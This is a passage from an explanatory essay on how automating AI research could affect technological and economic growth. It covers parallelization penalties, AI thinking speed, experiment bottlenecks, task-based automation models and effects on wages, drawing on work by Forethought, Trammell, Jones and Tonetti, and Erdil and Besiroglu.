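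| λ | Speed at which one researcher matches 1,000 normal ones | Normal researchers needed to match one who thinks ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 178 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 316 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 100,000 |

An AI company may be able to run fewer AI researchers at a higher speed, whereas a university can't exchange 50 professors for one who thinks 50 times as fast. Suppose the company's chips can run either 10 million AI researchers at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. If λ is 0.6, the smaller, faster group makes progress 4.8 times as quickly. The real advantage would be smaller, because chips work less efficiently when they run each copy of a model faster.

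The value of λ by itself didn't affect the earlier estimates of what extra researchers achieve, but it does matter for speed, whose returns are 1/β. If λ = 1 and β = 3.1, ten times as many researchers and ten times the speed both eventually make technology 2.1 times as good as it would otherwise have been. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1.55, values that fit Bloom and colleagues' data equally well, ten times as many researchers still give a factor of 2.1, but ten times the speed gives 4.4.

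### Estimates of λ

Few people have tried to measure λ directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a value of 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues, together with a β of 2.4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6 and acknowledges the lack of good evidence.

In an online discussion of AI research, one participant had lowered his median estimate to 0.4 and thought that Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the review of explosive growth, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Another participant found 0.4 very hard to believe because it would make 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI only as good as one of them thinking 16 times as fast. But he found it reasonable that 1,000 researchers would be as good as 100 who think 2.5 times as fast, which the same value implies. His own median was about 0.55 for changes of a realistic size.

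His objection suggests that a single exponent may not work all the way from one researcher to thousands. A second colleague can take over a separate part of the work, while the thousandth probably has to share a part with someone else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the exponents in its model change as AI research grows. This is more realistic, but it means we can infer less about a team of a million from today's research teams.

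The two participants may also have meant different things by λ. If a company doubles its researchers but not its computers, progress may speed up less than expected because people duplicate each other's work or because they wait for a free computer. Strictly, only the duplication is a parallelization penalty, so someone who also counts the waiting will estimate a lower λ.

### How fast AI systems think now

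An AI system's speed depends on how many tokens it writes per second and how many it needs for a task. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks at about 8 tokens per second. A model that writes 100 tokens per second would be about 12 times as fast by this measure.

The model's speed compares less favourably with a person's when measured by the time taken to complete a task. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human programming, which would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours at 100 tokens a second. The model would therefore be between 3.6 times faster than a person and 2.8 times slower. Because it can work around the clock, one copy would still do between 1.5 and 15 times as much work as an employee in a calendar week.

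These figures assume a writing speed of 100 tokens a second and apply only to tasks the model can do. Forecasts often assume that AI researchers will be 30 or 50 times as fast as people. A copy that used as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same work would have to write between 330 and 3,300 tokens a second to do 50 times as much as an employee in a week. Models that need fewer tokens, as OpenAI's newer ones did in mathematics, could reach that output more easily.

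### When experiments take as long as before

The formula v × N^λ assumes that everything speeds up, but faster thinking doesn't make a chemical reaction or a training run finish sooner. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, thinking 30 times as fast makes the project only 1.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could only double its speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If waiting took up a tenth of the project instead, the same increase in thinking speed would make the project 7.7 times as fast, and the maximum would be 10.

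Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking. The company would have enough additional computing power to run the copies, while computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

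Most of the researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. Their estimates for the overall pace of progress were far below 900:

| Researcher | Normal progress, and the time it would take with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
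| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

The fourth researcher expected the benefit to shrink over time, while the first and fifth expected it to grow.

Much of the disagreement was about how much more the copies could learn from the same computers. The copies could catch subtle bugs, stop hopeless experiments early and test more ideas on small models. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher pointed out that training a model on human feedback may not improve GPT-2, although it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a company that experimented only on small models might have discarded the method.

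The interviews covered only five researchers, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, so the sample is probably unrepresentative. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews also predate most current AI agents. They are still useful because the researchers were thinking about particular projects they had worked on, which is harder to do when estimating an exponent.

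Forethought also applied a simple growth model to the same scenario, in which thinking and computing power for experiments each account for half of software progress. With 30 times as many researchers, their combined thinking increases by a factor of 30^0.6, or 7.7, but progress increases by only the square root of that, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Together, these make progress 15 times as fast. Without the limit on computing power, the same λ would make progress 231 times as fast. In this example, the fixed supply of computing power reduces the gain more than the parallelization penalty does.

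Forethought compared this result with several surveys and other estimates and settled on a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. It chose a cautious figure partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

### Slow corporations

If a company would lose a great deal by having fewer and slower researchers, it should gain a great deal from having more and faster ones. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use this idea to estimate how much automation would speed up AI research. They compare three imaginary companies:

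| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

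AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they have 50 years to work in each calendar year. It has fewer chips than NormalCorp but uses them for longer, so the total amount of computing is the same. The assumed 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for AI systems coordinating better with each other.

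Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

Greenblatt and Lifland made the step up larger than the step down, a factor of 50 in employees compared with 5, to allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse as a company grows. An exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees has about the same effect as one of 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. Multiplying by a speed of 50 would give a factor of about 160 if everything sped up. If thinking accounts for only half of progress, as Forethought assumes, the factor is the square root of that, about 13, before counting the researchers' greater ability. Greenblatt's guess of 20 is therefore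 compatible with a fairly severe shortage of computing power.

The comparison works only if the gain from better research labour is similar to the loss from worse labour. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a wheat farm as a possible counterexample. With a hundredth of the water, the farm grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps if the amount of land stays the same. They doubt that AI research resembles this farm, because the computing power available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless. They also imagine slow-thinking aliens for whom NormalCorp is the fantastic, sped-up company. The aliens could use the farm argument to conclude that human researchers would hardly outperform them. Without specific evidence that returns fall sharply at the human level, humans have no better reason to make that argument than the aliens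 do.

Several readers disputed the symmetry. One wrote that AI companies have adapted their methods to the number of people and chips they have. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary training run in its week, so it would probably collapse. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have found better ways to use its chips, and nobody knows how well it would do. This weakens the argument, because some of SlowCorp's imagined difficulties come from the sudden change rather than from slow staff.

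Another objection was that progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The number of such experiments has not grown with computing power, because the biggest runs have grown too. If so, the ten-million-fold increase doesn't show that research can use any ratio of computers to people. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for models trained with perhaps a thousandth as much computing power, which would let it run many experiments near that scale. He estimated that this would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which an organisation that had sped up 20-fold could recover quickly. But this approach doesn't help with methods that work only on large models.

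A third reader thought tenfold more likely than 20-fold, because a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt agreed that the penalty for parallel work could be severe, but pointed out that even with an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to about a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's researchers would also think 50 times as fast. Duplication therefore reduces the advantage from having more researchers, which is smaller than the advantage from thinking faster.

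### A ceiling on parallel research

When λ is below 1, each additional researcher speeds up progress by less than the one before, but always by some amount. With λ = 0.4, 100,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast. The model therefore implies that a company with enough researchers could make any discovery in an afternoon. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

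His argument starts from the fact that ideas are non-rival. A second factory that copies the first doubles output, but a second research team that copies the first produces the same paper, which is worth almost nothing. Adding researchers therefore helps only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

Trammell gives the example of a project to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, before the factory improved. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but until they have one, extra engineers can't remove the wait for each round of installation and testing.

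He calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. If R is research effort and P is the largest amount that current tools can put to use, this can be written as

effective research = the smaller of R and P

If only 10,000 researchers can do useful work with today's tools, a million will make no more progress than 10,000. Better tools raise P. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. He thinks P has usually grown fast enough that progress was limited more by a lack of researchers. Automation could reverse this by making R grow much faster.

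Trammell distinguishes three cases once AI systems do all the research and their discoveries make it possible to run more of them:

- If P grows at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling never matters and the standard models are right.
- If P grows faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort, technology still advances explosively, but it takes longer.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

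Once P is the limit, the growth rate of technology in the idea production function is δ × P^λ / A^β. This rate rises only if P^λ grows faster than A^β, as the last case requires. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the number of researchers that tools can coordinate would have to grow more than 3.1 times as fast as technology.

In the standard models, full automation leads to a technological explosion if the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster in the past than the research effort behind it. In Trammell's model, this condition is still necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on how quickly P can grow. He expects automation to produce an explosion anyway, but thinks forecasts of its timing leave out an important number.

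No company could have enough chips to try every possible model at once. Trammell illustrates this with a model that has 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them all with current technology would take so much space that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers must therefore choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results. Some calculations within a training run also depend on previous ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't necessarily shorten each run.

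Trammell's ceiling applies to the number of researchers, and faster thinking partly avoids it. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast finishes the thinking between two experiments 50 times as quickly, even if that work can't be divided among several researchers. The experiments still take as long as the chips take to run them.

Nobody has measured how fast P grows. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Fixing the time helps separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later improvements, two effects that occur together in historical data.

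His accompanying paper suggests that the history of NanoGPT could also provide evidence. Different teams could have found past improvements at the same time if those improvements work independently, but researchers probably had to find them in order if each works only in combination with earlier ones. Such evidence would also help with the dispute over slow corporations, in which one reader complained that people were mostly trading intuitions about whether research consists of a few long chains of discoveries or many short ones.

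### Copies that think alike

AI researchers could have a higher or a lower λ than people, because copies of one model are unusually similar. Trammell considers this similarity a severe limitation today. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, they would tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed about it.

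He expects the problem to shrink. Developers can change a neural network much more easily than anyone can change a brain, so they could eventually train a team of models that differ from one another more than the people in any group do. This would give up some of the savings from training only one model, but training an existing model further for a particular role costs far less than training a new one.

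Copies are also easier to coordinate because they are similar. A new copy can start with the same parameters and background material as the other copies, and it can read their code and experiment logs. AI models presumably won't leave to found a competitor either, which Trammell says would help technological progress a great deal in some growth models. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought large gains might come from removing office problems such as teams that pursue their own interests and executives who slow down the flow of information. But he also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies run despite these problems.

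Being able to change speed could also help. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky's follow-up to *The Duplicator*, describes simulated people who speed up or slow down so that each team finishes its part of a project just when the others need it. Human companies can't do this, so they have to leave slack in their schedules.

Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. This would raise P, perhaps by a lot, but P would still be finite. If the number of AI researchers then kept growing quickly, it would eventually reach the new ceiling.

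### Speed that keeps rising

A one-time increase in thinking speed has a level effect, like a one-time increase in the number of researchers. The table compares a tenfold increase in each, using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Technology was growing by 1% a year before the change, the number of researchers otherwise grows as before, and experiments speed up along with thinking.

| Years after the change | Growth of technology, ten times as many researchers | Growth of technology, ten times the speed | Technology compared with no change, ten times as many | Technology compared with no change, ten times the speed |
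|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Eventually | 1% | 1% | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Higher speed gives more technology at every date, but growth still returns to 1%. A growth effect requires speed to keep rising. In that case the steady growth rate of technology is

g_A = (λ × g_N + g_v) / β

where g_N and g_v are the growth rates of the number of researchers and of their speed. If speed doubled every two years, it would add about 14 percentage points to the annual growth of technology for as long as the doubling continued.

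This result again depends on experiments speeding up. If experiments initially take half of each project's time and only thinking gets faster, the pace of research can at most double. Even a lasting rise in thinking speed then has only a level effect. Forethought's model has no such limit, because in it more thinking can always make up for some of the missing computing power. In that model, each doubling of thinking speed makes progress about 41% faster.

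The researchers' own work could also increase their thinking speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. Suppose AI systems design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point the equations give infinite speed.

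For this to happen, the time needed for each round of improvement has to shrink towards zero. Ord calls this the generation time and thinks it very unlikely that anyone can reduce it indefinitely. Suppose each round makes AI systems 10% more capable, and the rounds shorten from a year to a month. Growth rises from 10% to 214% a year, which looks like the beginning of hyperbolic growth. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth stays at 214% a year, which is exponential but still extremely fast, until the improvements run out.

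In Ord's examples, the minimum time for an improvement ranges from seconds, for an AI agent that rewrites the software tools around it, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system capable, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops also advance.

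## How well AI replaces human labour, and what the remaining tasks do to growth

A person who joins a workforce can in principle learn any job that other people do. An AI system adds labour only in the tasks it can perform, and the growth formulas so far are based on the assumption that it can perform all of them. If AI could do 90% of tasks, a billion digital workers might add less than a billion people would, because none of them could do the other 10%. How much less depends on how easily the economy can substitute one kind of work for another.

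### A house needs a plan and a builder

Suppose that producing a house takes two tasks, design and construction, and that each makes up half of the cost. AI can draw plans but can't lay bricks. With D for the amount of design work and C for the amount of construction work, economists often write output as

Y = (½ × D^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If design becomes 1% cheaper relative to construction, builders use about σ% more of it relative to construction. When σ is below 1, the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price, so design's share of spending falls.

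The table shows output if AI multiplies the amount of design work while the amount of construction work stays the same. Output starts at 1.

| σ | 10 times as much design | 1,000 times as much | Unlimited design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 | No limit |

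If σ were 1 or above, a handful of builders could put up any number of houses, given enough drawings. That is absurd, so σ must be below 1 for tasks like these.

In the table, the displaced human designers do no other work. If they all became builders as good as the existing ones, C would double, and unlimited design would raise output fourfold instead of twofold at σ = 0.5. Several of the estimates below differ mainly because only some assume that displaced workers move to other tasks.

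### Automation one task at a time

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this idea to model AI in a whole economy. Charles Jones also developed the semi-endogenous model, and Benjamin Jones studied the burden of knowledge. In their joint model, output requires many tasks, σ is below 1, and machines take over the tasks one by one. Charles Jones (2025) describes AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of such automation, which began with textile looms and steam engines and may extend to driverless cars and the work of paralegals and researchers.

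Each time machines take over a task, the existing machines have to cover more tasks and the existing workers can concentrate on fewer. Output then depends increasingly on the tasks that people still do. People also spend a growing share of their income on those tasks, because everything else gets cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so its price has risen relative to factory goods.

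This helps explain how automation could continue for so long while growth stayed steady and workers kept most of the income. In the model, explosive growth is still possible if AI automates every task in producing both goods and ideas.

### If people keep a tenth of the tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output would rise if AI took over all but a fraction f of tasks. At the start, every task receives the same amount of input, I, and output is A × I. AI then supplies unlimited input to the automated tasks, so these no longer hold anything back. The original inputs move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets I/f. Output becomes

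Y = A × (f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

so it has risen by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). If people keep a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1 (σ = 0.5), output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from removing the other tasks as a constraint, and another factor of ten from putting ten times as much input into each task that remains.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
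|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 5.7 | 7.2 | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 18 | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 5% | 42 | 72 | 400 | 21,700 |

These are level effects, but a large enough one can cause explosive growth while output rises to its new level. A 100-fold rise in output would be explosive if it took less than about 17 years, and a 27-fold rise if it took less than 12.

Gains this large depend heavily on the assumption of unlimited AI input. Suppose σ is 0.5, people keep a tenth of the tasks, and a digital worker produces as much as a person in the other tasks. Output would then rise only tenfold with nine digital workers for every human worker, 55-fold with 99, and 93-fold with 999. With today's 3.5 billion human workers, even the tenfold gain would require about 32 billion digital workers, far more than the hundreds of millions that forecasters expect by the end of 2027. Until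 chips become much more plentiful, their scarcity could limit output more than the human tasks do.

Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that nobody has good evidence on f. They consider this argument weaker than their arguments from full automation and use it mainly to show that explosive growth doesn't require AI to do everything.

### Why the last tasks matter most

The formula also shows how the pace of automation affects growth. With unlimited AI input, output is proportional to f^(−1/(1−σ)), which is the same expression written with σ. The growth rate is therefore

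growth = (share of all tasks automated this year / f) / (1−σ)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year. Output grows by 2% a year at first, by 4% when half the tasks remain, by 20% when a tenth remain and by 40% when a twentieth remain. Most of the growth comes at the end, when each task AI takes over is a large share of the remaining tasks that limit output.

If AI instead takes over 2% of the *remaining* tasks every year, growth stays at 4% a year forever, because the remaining tasks get scarcer as fast as each one becomes more valuable. Many optimistic forecasts differ from cautious ones in assuming that AI takes over a fixed share of the original tasks each year rather than a fixed share of the remaining ones.

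Erdil and Besiroglu think the first pattern is more likely, although the past looks more like the second. They accept that a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years wouldn't be explosive, since it amounts to 12% a year. But they doubt that full automation would take more than 30 to 40 years from the time AI begins to speed up growth, because computing power and software are improving quickly.

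### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much of US growth came from automation. In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Each task has a productivity level for machines and another for people, and both can rise.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

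With σ set at 0.3, concentrating workers on 1.7% fewer tasks each year raises the productivity of labour by 1.7% / 0.7, or 2.4% a year. The productivity of labour in this sense grew by 2.3% a year, so none of that growth is left to be explained by people getting better at their tasks or by other improvements. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2% a year, which in the model comes from machines improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

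In the model, switching a task from a person to a machine brings no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If firms had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved at those tasks as fast as they actually did.

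These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the weak link in their results. That version put the advantage at 5 points or more across all the industries they studied, and the March version lowered this to 3.

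Their choice of σ has more support. Estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower, because those estimates also include firms switching whole tasks to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu take similar estimates, from 0.45 to 0.87, and use them directly as σ between tasks. Computers provide further evidence. Their share of US business income rose to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. One would expect a falling share if σ is below 1.

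### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then let research raise the productivity of both machines and people. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research, which raises output again. They set the returns to research at one third, close to the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

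| | AI continues the past | The whole economy behaves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Annual improvement of machines beyond that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | About 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Infinite income in about two centuries | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |
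| If people always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

The figure of two centuries comes from *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February. In the first simulation, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. Whether machines will eventually do everything also makes almost no difference to growth for about 75 years, so an economist in those decades couldn't tell from growth statistics which future was coming.

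The strength of the feedback explains the difference between the simulations. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number that plays the same role as λ/β + d in the earlier models, so growth accelerates without limit if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after an extremely long time. At 2.06, a simple equation without separate tasks would give infinite income after 23 years. In the full model it takes almost 40 years, because people still have to do the tasks that machines are slowest to take over.

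In slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows slightly higher growth than the earlier figures, with 2.6% instead of 2.5% in the first simulation and 13% by 2040 in the second. Neither simulation represents human-equivalent AI arriving at a particular date. The dates in the second are also hard to take literally, because it starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate.

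### Would AI follow the old pattern?

Most published criticism concerns whether AI will automate tasks in the same way as earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in the model improves machines in general. In reality, companies would direct their research at a task that held back the whole economy, because automating it would be extremely valuable. The model also has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third input with their own investment.

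I think the point about directing research is the strongest of these. The model already allows machines to take over every task, so adding digital workers would change the results mainly if they arrived faster or could do more than past machines, and directed research is one reason they might. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

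The blog Bayesian Investor objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. It predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The low σ would then matter much less, because human labour would no longer be the scarce input. This reasoning is correct about the model, but it relies on a fast forecast of automation instead of a slow one, and the evidence on robots is still limited.

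Tasks may also be less separate than the model assumes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over several neighbouring steps at once. A step that AI does poorly might still be worth automating if doing so avoids handing work to a person and back. But one difficult step in the middle could break up an otherwise automatic process.

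Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the actual transition to mix them. Jones's slides also give self-driving cars as an example of slow automation, because more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 DARPA competition. He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that the eventual effect would still be large if it took 30 years instead of five.

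### Wages can rise before they fall

As in Hanson's model, people whom AI can fully replace can't earn more than the AI costs, so their wages fall as chips get cheaper. A shortage of chips would delay this by keeping AI expensive.

If people still have to do some tasks, AI can raise their wages by making those tasks scarce. The next table uses the same assumptions as the example with 99 digital workers per person and σ = 0.5. It leaves out ordinary machines and assumes people can move freely to the remaining tasks. Output per human worker and the wage both start at 1.

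| Share of tasks only people can do | Output per human worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 55 | 30 |
| 5% | 86 | 19 |
| 2% | 99 | 3.9 |
| 0% | 100 | 1 |

Wages rise 30-fold as AI takes over the first 90% of tasks, then fall back to where they started while output keeps rising. By the end, people and AI systems do the same work for the same pay, and almost all income goes to the owners of the AI systems. A government that looked only at wages while they were rising could easily conclude that automation didn't threaten them.

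The increase wouldn't reach everyone, because real workers can't move freely between jobs. Jones cites radiologists as workers who have benefited so far. There are more of them, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Driving is nearly all of an Uber driver's job, so Jones expects self-driving cars to lower drivers' pay.

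Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that bottlenecks and falling prices could make workers better off even after large job losses. A worker whose pay stays the same can buy more if AI makes most goods cheaper.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that more productive AI raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below a certain threshold, and lowers them above it. The threshold is well above standard estimates of the elasticity, which suggests that wages would rise. But those estimates come from machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks, so they are weak evidence about wages once AI can do all of them.

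### Physical work

For now, the biggest group of tasks that AI can't do is physical. Jones and Tonetti mention Moravec's paradox, which is that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution improved human balance, vision and dexterity over millions of years, but not the ability to prove theorems. So AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems before they could rewire an old building.

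Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of US output. If AI did all of this work in unlimited amounts and σ were 0.3, their formula gives a one-time rise in output of just under 20%. A later version, Jones's journal article, seems to use a lower σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that the article gives a gain of 19% from automating cognitive work worth half of all inputs, which fits a σ of 0.2.

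In both calculations, the displaced office workers remain idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were equally productive there, the gain in the first case would rise to about 48%. But many would need retraining, and even a 48% gain spread over ten years would add only about 4 percentage points to annual growth. The calculation also leaves out discoveries that AI researchers might make, which could improve robots, among other things.

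Explosive growth from partial automation therefore probably requires capable robots in large enough numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu consider difficult physical tasks one of the more convincing reasons automation might be slow. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people could keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people around 2030 at whichever of their examples growth requires, and doubts that growth requires caring for dementia patients.

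### Work that people keep by choice

People may also keep some tasks that AI could do. Laws could require a human judge or doctor, and companies that don't trust their AI systems may want people to make important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a higher value of f. They think distrust could plausibly prevent explosive growth if it left a quarter of tasks to people and σ was about a third, though they consider both values pessimistic.

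In other jobs, the customer wants a person. Computers play better chess than any human, but top players still earn money from tournaments because audiences want to watch people play. Some patients and parents may feel the same way about therapists and teachers. Unlike additional people, digital workers by definition can't provide such services.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same formula to these preferences. They guess that people would insist on human work for 5–10% of today's tasks and that σ is about 0.7, so output could still rise by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000. Even if people insisted on human work for 25% of tasks and σ were a third, output would rise eightfold. They say that an eightfold rise in less than a decade would be explosive growth, but over ten years it averages only 23% a year. The rise would have to take less than eight years to pass the 30% threshold.

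The eightfold gain also depends on people moving from other jobs into human services, which would give the economy four times as many teachers, carers and performers. If nobody moved, output would only double. Jones also suggests that people may value art, music and sport involving other people more as they get richer, which would raise f, the share of tasks that still need people, and reduce the gain.

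Erdil and Besiroglu respond that AI systems might one day own property and spend money without sharing this preference for human work. They also point out that other things matter besides total output. Chip production, energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if human services held back measured output, since few buyers care whether a person made their chips.

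## AI researchers whose discoveries raise their own number

When a human researcher finds a better algorithm, the number of human researchers stays the same. In Kremer's model of early history, discoveries did increase the population, but only as fast as parents could raise children. AI researchers could increase their own number much faster. If they find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the chips that ran a million of them can run two million, without anyone having to build more chips or sell anything first. All two million can then look for the next improvement.

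In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether this loop could keep accelerating AI progress if the stock of chips stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean everything in an AI system except the hardware, such as training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools.

The AI workforce could be large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. But a large workforce doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating,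 because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### When software progress speeds itself up

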